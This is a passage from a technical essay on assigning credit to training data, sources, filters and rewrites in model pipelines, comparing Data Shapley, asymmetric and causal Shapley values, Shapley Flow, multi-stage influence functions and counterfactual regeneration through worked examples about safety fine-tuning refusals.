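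Counting sources first protects them from losing credit to exact copies. If someone copies every dataset in a collection and submits the copies as separate units, symmetry gives each original and its copy the same score, because swapping them never changes the training data. The copies then get half the total. Under Asymmetric Data Shapley, the copies get only what they add once the originals are present, which is zero if duplicating everything leaves the trained model unchanged.

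Fine-tuning often doesn't meet that condition. If a developer makes a fixed number of passes through the data, duplicating every example doubles the number of updates. The copies would then get credit for the extra training, even though their text added nothing new.

### Credit for filters

A filter or a label check is harder to score than a dataset because it does nothing without data to work on. Zheng and colleagues consider a dataset $D$ that adds $a$ to the utility and an audit $b$ that corrects its labels and adds a further $\gamma$. Data Shapley also needs the value of the audit with no data, which we can call $x$. It then gives

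$$\phi_D=a+\frac{\gamma-x}{2},\qquad \phi_b=\frac{\gamma+x}{2}$$

The natural assumption is $x=0$, which gives the audit $\gamma/2$ and adds the other half of the audit's improvement to the data's credit. Asymmetric Data Shapley gives the data $a$ and the audit $\gamma$, without using $x$.

The same calculation works for the filters in a safety pipeline. Suppose a model refuses 30 more harmful requests than the base model when trained on unfiltered answers, and 40 more when trained on filtered ones. The ordered rule credits the answers with 30 refusals and the filter with 10, although the filter produced no text. Data Shapley would credit them with 35 and 5. The ordered rule credits the final rewrite in Anthropic's pipeline with the full 18 percentage points by which that rewrite reduced misconduct, because every other step came before it.

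The filter's score depends on how bad its input was. A filter that looks for unsafe answers gets no credit if a careful teacher writes none, but the same filter would get a lot of credit after a careless teacher. The score fairly describes what the filter did in this pipeline but is a poor guide to what it would do in another.

Filters can also overlap. If two filters would each add 10 refusals alone but only 11 together, the one that runs first gets credit for 10 and the other for 1. Developers often run the less demanding filter first to save compute, and under this rule that choice would also determine the credit.

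### Training order and joining order

Zheng and colleagues also consider a developer who trains a model on one dataset, saves it, and continues training on a second dataset with identical contents. The first dataset adds 5 units of utility and the second adds 1. Data Shapley also requires the utility that the second dataset would have added to the original model. If that is also 5, Data Shapley credits each dataset with 3, while Asymmetric Data Shapley credits the first with 5 and the second with 1.

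In this example, the datasets join the coalition in the order in which the model trained on them, but the two orders can differ. We use the joining order to divide credit. If A and B are in the same shuffled fine-tuning set, the model may well see B before A, but A still joins first because B descends from it. The model trained on both is the same whichever one we imagine joining first.

The order in which datasets are counted for credit can matter even when the order of training doesn't. In the idealised version of the preference training that Tamine and colleagues studied, the model ends up the same whichever dataset is used first. But if two datasets overlap, someone still has to decide which gets credit for the overlap.

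The order of ancestry can also conflict with the order of training. A developer might fine-tune on a large set of rewrites and then on a small set of the human originals. The originals come first by ancestry but last in training, so no arrangement into ordered groups satisfies both orders. The developer has to choose which dependence the scores should reflect.

When training happens in stages, the ordered rule can take much less compute. If the saved model captures everything relevant about the earlier stages, the developer can score a later stage by training from that checkpoint instead of starting again. This shortcut fails when the later stage also needs earlier data, for instance to check new examples for duplicates.

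### Experiments with ordered groups

To test how much the two rules differ, Zheng and colleagues generated 100 artificial classification problems, each with three original datasets. In one version they added two rounds of exact copies. The originals' share of the credit fell to a half and then to a third under Data Shapley, but didn't change under Asymmetric Data Shapley. In the other version they added useful data, beginning with extra examples of an under-represented class. Data Shapley gave those examples almost no credit and assigned most of the improvement to the originals, while Asymmetric Data Shapley credited the examples with the improvement that came from adding them.

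The ordered scores for each group follow from group efficiency, so the experiment could not have produced evidence against the rule. It measures the size of the disagreement but does not test which side is right.

A second experiment added a deduplication service. Two contributors supplied images of handwritten digits, some of which appeared in both collections with conflicting labels. The service kept one version of each image it recognised as a duplicate, and a final unit was an exact copy of the cleaned data. Across 100 such markets, the whole pipeline raised balanced accuracy by about 0.38 over a baseline of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues also tried four conventions for valuing coalitions that could not occur in the pipeline, such as the copy without its sources.

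| Rule and convention | Original data | Deduplication | Worthless copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley, train on whatever is present | 0.235 | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Data Shapley, ignore units after the first incomplete group | 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Data Shapley, add any missing sources | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Data Shapley, use the baseline score | 0.423 | 0.042 | −0.085 |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley, any convention | 0.366 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

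Under the most direct convention, Data Shapley gave more than a third of the credit to a copy that improved nothing. Under another, it gave nearly the same scores as the ordered rule. A developer who uses Data Shapley for a pipeline with services therefore has to state and defend a convention.

This argument is stronger for deduplication than for the copy, because deduplication requires other data, while anyone can train on the copy alone and measure the result. The ordered rule excludes that measurement because the copy could not have existed without its sources. This reason concerns how the copy was made, so someone who only wants to know what the existing files can do may reasonably reject it.

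Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the scores help a developer who already owns some original examples choose from a pool of derived ones. The tests used census records, handwritten digits and handwritten letters, with 100 randomised trials for each. They ranked the derived examples by each rule, then added or removed up to 30% of them and trained simple classifiers. The ordered rule's rankings generally gave better average accuracy than those from Data Shapley, leave-one-out or chance.

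The likely reason is that the ordered rule values each derived example alongside the originals, which is how this developer will use it. Data Shapley also gives weight to coalitions without the originals, so it credits a derived example for repeating what the developer already has. This is good evidence for using the ordered rule when the sources are certain to stay in the training set. It has little bearing on what whoever wrote the sources deserves.

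The only experiment with language models covered 30 rounds of buying data to train a model that would answer consumer surveys in place of people. In each round, a developer chose one of three sets of 50 product ratings, fine-tuned the model on it and used the updated model in the next round. In the three sets, 30%, 60% and 90% of the ratings came from the wrong preferences. Across four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, purchases based on Asymmetric Data Shapley led to the lowest error by the end, ahead of leave-one-out and random choice.

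Zheng and colleagues left Data Shapley out of this comparison because applying it across all 30 rounds would have required an exponential number of fine-tuning sequences. Within a round, the three candidates belong to one group, so their ordered scores are ordinary Shapley values calculated from the current model. A developer who recalculated Shapley values every round would therefore have bought the same data. The study shows that averaging over subsets works better than leave-one-out when candidates overlap, but it does not test the ordering of sources and descendants. It measured errors in estimated product preferences, not safety.

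### Branching ancestry

Ordered groups are a crude summary of ancestry. In the four-unit case from the previous section, they put both sources, A1 and A2, before both rewrites, B1 and B2. Each source scores 10 and each rewrite scores 2, whether each rewrite overlaps with its own source or with the other one. Semivalues also fail to distinguish these two possibilities.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows any pattern of ancestry without cycles. It builds on Faigle and Kern's precedence Shapley value (1992), which averages equally over all orders in which each unit comes after its own ancestors. B1 must therefore come after A1 but can come before A2, and six orders qualify in the four-unit case. If the rewrites overlap with their own sources, each source still scores 10 and each rewrite 2. If they overlap with the other source, each source scores 8.67 and each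 rewrite 3.33, because B1 sometimes comes before A2 and is credited with their overlap. The more detailed record of ancestry thus distinguishes two cases that every semivalue scores the same.

Lee and colleagues add a positive weight $\lambda_i$ to each unit, so that a developer can also take account of trust or legal risk. The probability of an allowed order is

$$p(\pi)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k}$$

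where $\pi_t$ is the unit in position $t$ and $M_t$ contains those of the first $t$ units that have no descendants among them. We can think of filling the order from the back, choosing among the units in $M_t$ at each step. A larger weight makes a unit likelier to take a late place. The factor $|M_t|$ ensures that all allowed orders are equally likely when the weights are equal.

Redundant data usually scores lower when it is counted late, because other units have already made most of its contribution. Data that works best in combination can score higher. The weights therefore represent how much data a coalition should already contain before a unit joins it, and are not simply discounts.

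To test the method, Lee and colleagues simulated eight providers who each supplied 100 images to a classifier. One owned the originals, and another rotated or blurred them. Four trained image generators on the original and altered images, a copier duplicated images from both sets, and a poisoner did the same but changed the labels. On handwritten digits, Data Shapley gave the copier too much credit for reused data. Dividing the providers into the owner and everyone else favoured the owner but still gave the copier a positive score. When the method used the full pattern of ancestry, the copied data received a negative value.

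Giving larger weights to the altered, copied and poisoned images reduced their scores further. The researchers chose those weights because they expected the images to be less useful, so the lower scores partly reflect that expectation. They recommend varying one weight at a time to see which scores depend on it.

### Penalties instead of fixed orders

A later method by the same team turns the ban on certain orders into a penalty. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, give each pair a strength $\omega_{ij}$ for the claim that $i$ should precede $j$. Let $V(\pi)$ be the total strength of the claims that an order violates. With equal individual weights, the probability of the order is

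$$p(\pi)\propto e^{-\beta V(\pi)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how severe the penalty is. For A and B, the source comes first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\omega})$, where $\omega$ is the strength of the claim that A precedes B.

| Penalty $\beta\omega$ | Probability that A joins first | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 30.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 38.3 | 6.7 |
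| no limit | 100% | 40 | 5 |

Symmetric scoring and strict source-first scoring are the two extremes. A developer might choose something in between for a rewrite that only loosely follows its source.

Penalties also allow the generalised rule to score units that form a cycle. In Reflection's pipeline for Beam, each round's model helps generate the prompts that train the next one. If the developer treats "the prompts" and "the model" as two units covering all the rounds, each is an ancestor of the other. Splitting the units by round would remove the cycle and probably give more informative scores, if the developer kept separate records for each round.

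Lee and colleagues applied the generalised rule to an ensemble of 20 older language models. One model combined the members' answers to 80 two-part prompts and graded the result. The average grade was the utility. Human votes between pairs of models set the pairwise priorities, and a preference for open models set the individual weights. Without either priorities or weights, GPT-4 led with a score of 1.26. With a strong penalty for contradicting the votes, its score rose to 6.85, more than five times the runner-up's. When both settings were strong, the open model Guanaco-33B led with 3.98 and GPT-4 came fourth with 1.05.

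The utilities were the same throughout, so the choice of priorities alone changed the winner. Lee and colleagues conclude that priority-aware valuation is "not a one-button operation" and recommend reporting scores over a range of settings. The experiment involved no training data, but the same warning applies to a payment scheme in which someone must choose $\beta$.

### Who gets the shared credit

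The main objection to counting sources first is that the order decides the most contentious part of the result. If $p$ is the probability that A joins first, A scores $5+35p$. The 5 and the overlap of 35 come from the four training runs, but $p$ has to come from somewhere else. According to the documentation for *shapr* (2025), a package for explaining predictions, for example, the user has to specify the causal ordering before the software can calculate asymmetric scores.

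Another experiment by Frye and colleagues shows how much an ordering alone can change the scores. They trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. Each recording was an arbitrary snapshot, so no part of it was systematically more informative than another. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit across the whole second. When earlier steps had to be added first, scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. These scores correctly describe what each step adds to the steps before it, but they are not evidence that the beginning of a recording matters more. If a collection of interchangeable refusals were ordered by date of writing, the earliest would likewise get most of the credit.

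Defenders of source-first scoring can answer that they put A before B because a model used A to make B, and that they wouldn't order two independent refusals by date. They can also argue that symmetric scoring gives people an incentive to submit copies, which take credit from the original author, while source-first scoring credits a rewriter only for an improvement. If A were a clumsy refusal worth 10 alone, and B were a polished version worth 45 with or without A, the rewriter would still receive 35.

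Those are good reasons to prefer the rule for payments, but the incentives depend on honest records. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not stop people from manipulating timestamps, claims about provenance or the boundaries between units. Frye and colleagues also warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their method.

When the order is uncertain, Zheng and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over all plausible orders. If the evidence isn't good enough to assign exact probabilities, they calculate the highest and lowest score that each unit could receive. Suppose the probability that A preceded B, judging from the records, is between 0.6 and 0.9. A's score then lies between 26 and 36.5, and B's between 8.5 and 19. A developer could pay both authors the lower amounts and hold the remaining 10.5 in reserve until it had better evidence.

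The width of each range is the uncertainty about the order multiplied by the size of the overlap, here $0.3\times35$. Better records are therefore worth obtaining only when the units interact. Zheng and colleagues illustrated this with three data-cleaning services that might have run in any order. In the version with the most duplicated data, logs from 400 earlier runs reduced the average range from 0.0197 to 0.0061 and the reserve from 3.6% to 1.1% of the total. This assumes that the earlier runs followed the same pattern as the one in question.

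Errors in the recorded ancestry can also affect the scores. Lee and colleagues tested the Priority-Aware Shapley Value on the census data by adding or deleting one link at a time. Most changes moved the scores by less than 5% overall, but a few had a much larger effect. Replacing the broad groups that Frye and colleagues used with a more detailed pattern of ancestry also changed the scores noticeably. When time is limited, it therefore makes sense to check the most influential links first, although the test did not measure how often real lineage records are wrong.

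Averages and ranges help a developer who doesn't know whether A came before B, but not one who knows that it did and doubts that A should therefore get credit for all 35 overlapping refusals. Even when the ancestry is a known fact, crediting the overlap to the ancestor is a policy choice. So is symmetric scoring, since it amounts to setting $p$ at one half regardless of the records.

### When units need each other

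Source-first scoring favours sources only when the units overlap, and it disfavours them when the units complement each other. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) studied the problem for engineers who want to trace a fault, such as a poor mobile connection, back through interference to the configuration of a base station. They measured how much of the variation in an outcome each input explains.

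In one case, the outcome is $X_1X_2$, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed around zero. Knowing $X_1$ alone doesn't change the expected outcome, so if $X_1$ enters first, it scores zero and $X_2$ gets all the credit, although the two play identical roles. For the outcome $(2X_1+2X_2)^2$, the input that enters second gets three times as much credit as the other. Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for finding root causes, since the immediate cause can get most of the credit.

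The dividend again explains this, because it goes to the latest member of a coalition whether it is positive or negative. The dividend is negative when units overlap, as A and B may, so the earlier unit gets more credit, and positive when two units need each other, so the later one does. This is why the label audit received its full $\gamma$. Anyone who welcomes that result has to accept the same treatment of $X_1$ and $X_2$, or explain why a filter should be credited with its improvement when the second of two inputs should not be credited with their joint product.

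Kelen and colleagues propose restricting the predictor to a sum of separate functions of its inputs, which removes many of these cases. A developer fine-tuning a language model has no obvious equivalent. Many steps in safety pipelines depend on each other, and the most important source may be one that has no effect on its own.

Suppose a teacher model uses a written safety policy to write answers. The policy alone adds no refusals, while the teacher's answers would add 10 refusals without the policy and add 40 with it.

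| Order or grouping | Policy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| policy first | 0 | 40 |
| same group | 15 | 25 |
| teacher first | 30 | 10 |

The policy came first and guided every answer, so a rule meant to protect sources gives it no credit. Grouping the policy with the answers seems fairer, but the developer then needs to know the figure of 10. The developer can't get that figure by deleting files, because the existing answers already reflect the policy. The teacher would have to rewrite the answers without the policy.

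## The view that removing a source should also change its descendants

Unlike deleting files, having the teacher rewrite its answers without the policy changes a source and lets everything downstream change too. Supporters of this view want to base scores on such experiments. They argue that if we imagine that nobody wrote A, we should also imagine that the model had no refusal to rewrite.

### Interventions on a model's inputs

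This approach also began as a way of explaining predictions. It depends on the difference between observing something and bringing it about, which Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *Causal Machine Learning* with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler is running learns something about the season, and so about the chance of rain, but would learn nothing about either by switching it on. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(D=d)$ for setting $D$ to the value $d$. This cuts $D$ off from its usual causes, but anything that $D$ affects can still respond.

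Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use such interventions to define the utility of a coalition of inputs $S$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

This is the model's average prediction after we set the inputs in $S$ to their actual values and let the others respond. For example, setting the season changes the likely temperature, but not the other way round. The rest of the calculation is the ordinary Shapley formula.

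Heskes and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Shapley values that treat the inputs as independent credited both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values credited them mostly to the season. Causal Shapley values credited both season and temperature, and differed between the two days because 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

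The method also splits each contribution in two. Let $d_i(S)$ be the average prediction when we set input $i$ but the inputs outside the coalition keep the distribution they had before. Then

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\underbrace{d_i(S)-v(S)}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{v(S\cup\{i\})-d_i(S)}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

Suppose a model predicts $\beta x_2$ from the temperature $x_2$ without using the season $x_1$, but the season shifts the expected temperature by $\alpha x_1$.

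| Rule | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| inputs treated as independent | $0$ | $\beta x_2$ |
| causal, all orders | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2-\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| causal, season first | $\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2-\alpha\beta x_1$ |

All of the season's credit is indirect, because it can affect the prediction only through temperature.

Asymmetric Shapley values change the weight given to each order of arrival, while causal Shapley values change the utilities and therefore the game itself. Heskes and colleagues call the two choices orthogonal, and the last row of the table combines them. They suggest putting causes first when events have a clear order in time, and using all orders when causal knowledge is uncertain. In one of their examples, assuming a causal link of zero strength between two inputs changed the asymmetric scores from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2 but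 left the symmetric scores unchanged.

### From inputs to training data

Heskes and colleagues built their method for the inputs of a trained model. An input always has some value, so leaving it out means averaging over the values it might take. But a training example can be absent, so removing one requires deciding what happens to its descendants. Computing each utility also requires training a new model, whereas explaining a prediction can involve querying the same model thousands of times.

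The Shapley formula does carry over, since it works for any utilities. So does the idea that influence runs only from cause to effect. If a model makes two rewrites of A, removing A affects both, but removing one rewrite doesn't affect the other, even though they will probably resemble each other.

When a source is missing, the developer can drop its descendants or have the model regenerate them without it. To score both options, let unit B be the rewriting step instead of the finished text. Suppose that without A the model would write its own refusal, and training on this refusal alone would give 45 refusals out of 100.

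| If A is missing, B's text | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays as it is | 20 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| disappears | 20 | 60 | 20 | 65 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| comes from a new run without A | 20 | 60 | 45 | 65 | 30 | 15 |

The scores in every row are ordinary Shapley values, so they satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms, including symmetry. A and B score differently in the lower two rows because they no longer make the same marginal contributions. One can therefore credit sources more than rewrites without giving up symmetry.

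Dropping descendants denies the rewriting model any credit for what it could have done unaided, whereas regenerating them gives it that credit. If we always count A before B, though, the scores are 40 and 5 in every row, because that order never uses the coalition containing only B. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues' ordered scores for the deduplication market were the same under every convention for impossible coalitions.

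The table departs from Heskes and colleagues' formula in one respect. Under the formula, setting B to its actual value would keep its text in place even without A, and leaving B unset while A is present would still let the model generate a rewrite. If a fresh rewrite works as well as the original, the utilities become 20 with neither example, 65 with A alone, 60 with B alone and 65 with both, so A scores 25 and B scores 20. B's score is much higher than when removing A also removes B, because its text remains available without A.

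In the written-policy example from the previous section, regeneration supplies the developer's missing figure, so the policy can get its Shapley value of 15 instead of zero. If we assume that there would be no answers without the policy, the policy and the teacher get 20 each.

Regeneration is also the only way to credit something that never reaches the student, such as the ethical instruction that Kutasov and colleagues gave the generating model. They removed the instruction before training, so the whole drop of about 12 points in the student's misalignment rate was an indirect effect.

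When a source and its descendant overlap, the split between direct and indirect effects depends on the starting point. Deleting A from the full set reduces refusals by 5 if B stays and by 45 if B is deleted too, so A's direct effect seems to be 5 and its indirect effect 40. But if we start from the base model, adding A alone produces 40 more refusals and then adding B produces another 5, so the direct effect is 40 and the indirect effect 5. The total is 45 either way. A developer who reports a direct effect needs to say which starting point it refers to, or average over several.

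### What a rewrite adds of its own

We might instead want to credit B only with what the rewriting model contributed. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, imagine three authors who write a document in turn. The second author receives the first section, adds another and passes both on. The second author could have changed the first section, so an ordinary intervention on the document at that stage affects both sections, but the second author's intrinsic contribution is only the section they added.

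To make this precise, Janzing and colleagues write each variable as a function of its parents and a noise term:

$$X_j=f_j(PA_j,N_j)$$

The noise $N_j$ represents what is new at that step. Substituting these equations into each other gives the final outcome $X_n$ as a function of the noise terms alone. The value of a coalition of noise terms is how much knowing them reduces uncertainty about $X_n$, measured for example by variance. The Shapley formula then divides the total uncertainty among the terms.

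In the corresponding experiment, we let $X_j$ depend on its parents as usual and replace only its noise with a fresh random draw, rather than setting $X_j$ to a value we choose. Janzing and colleagues call this a structure-preserving intervention. When $X_j$ is a rewrite of a draft, this means giving the same draft to the same model and sampling again.

An exact copy gets no credit because it has no noise of its own. Janzing and colleagues point out that causal Shapley values in their original form would still give it credit, because they include the case in which someone sets the copy while its source remains unknown. But if the developer's records omit that B came from A, B's "own" contribution includes everything it inherited from A.

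Suppose a developer reruns the invented pipeline many times, with different human drafts and different random draws by the rewriting model. The number of refusals has a variance of 25, of which the choice of draft accounts for 16 and the rewriting model's draws for 9. If the two parts simply add, those are their intrinsic contributions. (In practice, randomness in training would take a share too.)

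These numbers measure what makes refusals vary, not why there are so many. A rewriting model that improved every draft, with no randomness, would score zero. That seems wrong for a safety pipeline, where reliable improvement is the goal. Janzing and colleagues accept this kind of result in their own setting. They note that the driver of a bank's money van could steal the money, but an economic account of the bank's revenue would mention this only if it happened often enough to matter. A developer who wants to credit a reliable rewriter can treat the choice of rewriting model as another variable and compare it with the alternatives, including no rewriting.

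### Credit for the links

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to crediting variables and instead credit the links in the causal graph. Asymmetric Shapley values can give all the credit to a root cause and none to the steps through which it acts, while causal Shapley values make a cause share its credit with its effects.

The invented pipeline has three links: from A to the student, from A to B, and from B to the student. Cutting the link from A to the student means leaving A out of the training set but still showing it to the rewriting model. Cutting the link from A to B means training the student on A but giving the rewriting model no input, in which case we assume it writes nothing.

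Shapley Flow adds the routes in different orders and credits each change in the outcome to every link on the route that caused it. The direct route and the route through B each add 40 refusals if added first and 5 if added second. Each route therefore averages 22.5, and so does each of the three links. The two links leaving A get 45 in total, as do the two links reaching the student.

The credit entering B equals the credit leaving it. Wang and colleagues derive this from an axiom they call boundary consistency, which requires a link to get the same credit wherever we draw the line between the system we are explaining and its inputs. A developer can then say that A was responsible for all 45 refusals and that half of them came through the rewrite, without counting anything twice.

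Shapley Flow recovered both direct and indirect effects without error on linear models, where the correct values are known, while each competing method got at least one wrong. This checks that the method works when given the correct graph. In a second test, on health data from 9,932 people, Wang and colleagues drew the graph themselves and described it as an oversimplification.

The small graph above is incomplete because it omits the rewriting model, so A gets credit for the model's work. Adding the model as a second source with its own link to B would give it a share of the credit, but only if the developer knows what A and the model would each have produced without the other.

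### Tracing influence through two stages of training

All these scores require many training runs. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extends influence functions to models that are pre-trained and then fine-tuned, so a developer can trace the final model's behaviour back to a pre-training example without retraining.

The calculation has three steps.

1. Estimate how the pre-trained parameters $\theta_{\text{pt}}$ would shift if pre-training example $z$ had slightly more or less weight. This is the ordinary influence function.
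2. Estimate how that shift would move the parameters $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ that the model has after fine-tuning.
3. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour to find how much it would change.

The second step is straightforward if the developer freezes the pre-trained layers and trains only new ones on top. It is harder when fine-tuning changes everything. If the fine-tuning loss had a single lowest point, training would end there wherever it started, and the pre-training data would have no influence at all. Real networks usually settle somewhere near their starting point. Chen and colleagues represent this by adding a penalty for moving away from it:

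$$\theta_{\text{ft}}=\arg\min_\theta\;L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Up to a positive constant, the estimated effect of removing $z$ on a behaviour $f$ is then

$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{pt}}(z;\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

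where $\ell_{\text{pt}}$ is the pre-training loss on one example and $H_{\text{pt}}$ and $H_{\text{ft}}$ are the Hessians of the two stages. Read from right to left, the expression follows the three steps.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimates on small image classifiers by removing individual pre-training images and repeating both stages. With the pre-trained layers frozen, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.62 for photographs and 0.47 for handwritten digits. When fine-tuning updated those layers too, the correlation for photographs fell to 0.40. Replacing the Hessians with identity matrices, which saves most of the computation, reduced the correlation for digits from 0.47 to 0.17. Tripling the fine-tuning data and the number of training steps reduced the average size of the influence scores from 0.22 to 0.15, as we would expect if later training partly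 overwrites earlier training.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to need less computation. They first searched for pre-training texts similar in meaning to the test question, then calculated influence only for those. They also used EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's Hessian separately using much smaller matrices.

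They used two pairs of open models, with 0.56 to 2.8 billion parameters, to check the assumption that parameters stay close. Fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original size. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't prove that training behaved as if the penalty were there.

Bao and colleagues then asked a fine-tuned model factual questions, such as where a person was born, and tested whether the scores could identify sentences stating the answer. With suitable settings, the two-stage method did better than word matching and than an influence function that used only the fine-tuned model, but its retrieval was still far from perfect. The test also counts any sentence containing the fact as correct, even though the model may have learned the fact from a different sentence.

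### Inheritance through text

These methods track what a model inherits through its weights, but a rewrite inherits from its source through text, and the formula has no term for that. It treats the fine-tuning examples as fixed, so changing $z$ can alter the starting point of fine-tuning but not the data. The methods fit A even less well. The rewriting model only read A as part of a prompt, so A never changed that model's weights. If the student also started from a different base model, the two models may have no weights in common.

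Text is hard to include because it consists of separate tokens. A tiny change in the teacher's weights usually leaves its output exactly the same, and occasionally changes a word and everything after it. The probability of each possible text does change smoothly, however. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses this to train a generator whose output improves a student:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{x\in D}r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\Bigr]$$

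The generator $\pi_\theta$ produces a dataset $D$, the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ trains a student on it, and $\Phi$ is a measure of the student. The reward $r(x)$ is the influence of example $x$ on that measure. Each example therefore contributes its reward multiplied by the direction in which the generator would have to change to make that example more likely.

The paper uses this chain to train generators, but it could in principle also help assign credit. If an influence function estimates how a document shifted the teacher's weights, multiplying that shift by the gradient above would estimate the document's effect on the student through the text. The result would combine the errors of two influence estimates. It would also cover only small changes to the teacher, which excludes taking A out of a prompt.

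The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model's own attempts become its next training set. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) calls this a circular dependency that existing attribution methods fail to capture, and limits its own analysis to one round of training at a time. *RL-IF* (2026) defines leave-one-out influence over several rounds, in which an example can affect later updates and, in principle, the model's later attempts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) observes that two counterfactuals that agree for a fixed dataset diverge once the learner shapes its own future data. Here, one such counterfactual removes A but keeps B, and another replaces B with whatever would have existed without A.

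### The cost of a rerun and the role of chance

The direct alternative is to run the generator again without the source. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* warns that judging a generator by the effects of whole datasets could take thousands of times more compute than an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because every judgement requires training a student model. Scoring sources by regeneration would also require training a student for every judgement.

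Regenerating the text can be cheap. Anthropic's advice data came to about 3 million tokens, so at an assumed price of $10 per million, regenerating the final text would cost $30. Drafts and reviews might multiply that several times. But a pipeline with six units has 64 coalitions, and repeating each one ten times would mean training and testing 640 students, most of them on their own generated dataset. That may be feasible for a small student and a handful of steps, but it is not feasible for thousands of individual drafts unless the developer samples a few coalitions or groups the drafts.

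Dropping a removed source's descendants takes less computation than regenerating them. It requires a record of ancestry but no generator, and it leaves fewer distinct training sets. Five sources with one rewrite each have 1,024 coalitions, but only 243 distinct training sets if a rewrite is always removed with its source.

Repeats are necessary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two reruns would differ even if the developer changed nothing. Suppose the number of refusals varies between identical reruns with a standard deviation of 4. The difference between one run with A and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 5.7, enough to hide an effect of 5. Averaging eight runs of each kind reduces that standard deviation to 2.

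Another option is to use the same random numbers both times. A model gives each possible next token $k$ a score $s_k$, and ordinary sampling is equivalent to adding a random number $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and choosing the token with the highest sum:

$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_k\,(s_k+g_k)$$

The developer can save the random numbers used to generate a text, then remove the source from the prompt and generate again with the same numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this to produce alternative versions of students' writing. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the method needs little more memory than normal generation. The new text also tends to stay close to the original, because a different token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. If nobody saved the random numbers, *Gumbel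 Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer values that would have produced the existing text.

Using the same random numbers for both texts can make a comparison less noisy, but probably not by much once the texts have diverged and the same number applies to a different point in the sentence. It also doesn't identify a uniquely correct alternative, because other sampling procedures give each token the same probability as the original procedure but would produce a different text after the change. Janzing and colleagues' scores have the same weakness, since they can depend on which equations we assume even when the observable probabilities are identical. This ambiguity matters only to someone asking what a particular rewrite would have said, and independent reruns are enough to estimate an average effect.

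### When nobody can rerun the pipeline

Critics can reasonably object that these scores depend on experiments nobody will run. The teacher may be a commercial model that its owner has withdrawn, or the prompts may be lost. Outsiders could check a score based on files themselves, but they would have to trust the developer's account of a rerun.

But developers do rerun parts of their pipelines. Kutasov and colleagues generated data with and without the ethical instruction, and with and without the final rewrite. The reference run in Ding, Huang and Dong's robot experiments was another rerun. Reruns are practical when the units are a few steps or datasets. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) goes further by pre-training models on data from a controllable generator that records how it made each task, so researchers can change the training corpus and check attributions against the result.

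If regeneration is impossible, a developer can train once with A's descendants and once without them. In the invented example, these runs give A values of 5 and 45 respectively. The regenerated figure, 20, lies between them because the model's unaided refusal is better than no example but worse than its rewrite of A. The regenerated figure will often lie between the other two, but it may not, because a model without a good draft to work from might write something that does more harm than having no example.

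A rerun also doesn't show what would have taken A's place. If A's author had refused the job, the developer might have hired someone else who wrote an equally good refusal, and so would have lost nothing without A. Janzing and colleagues make the general point that the causal impact of an action depends on the alternatives we compare it with. The next applicant's refusal is the right comparison for deciding whether to hire someone, but "no refusal at all" is probably fairer for deciding payment, because comparing people with the next applicant would leave most of them with almost nothing.

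### Negative credit for breakfast

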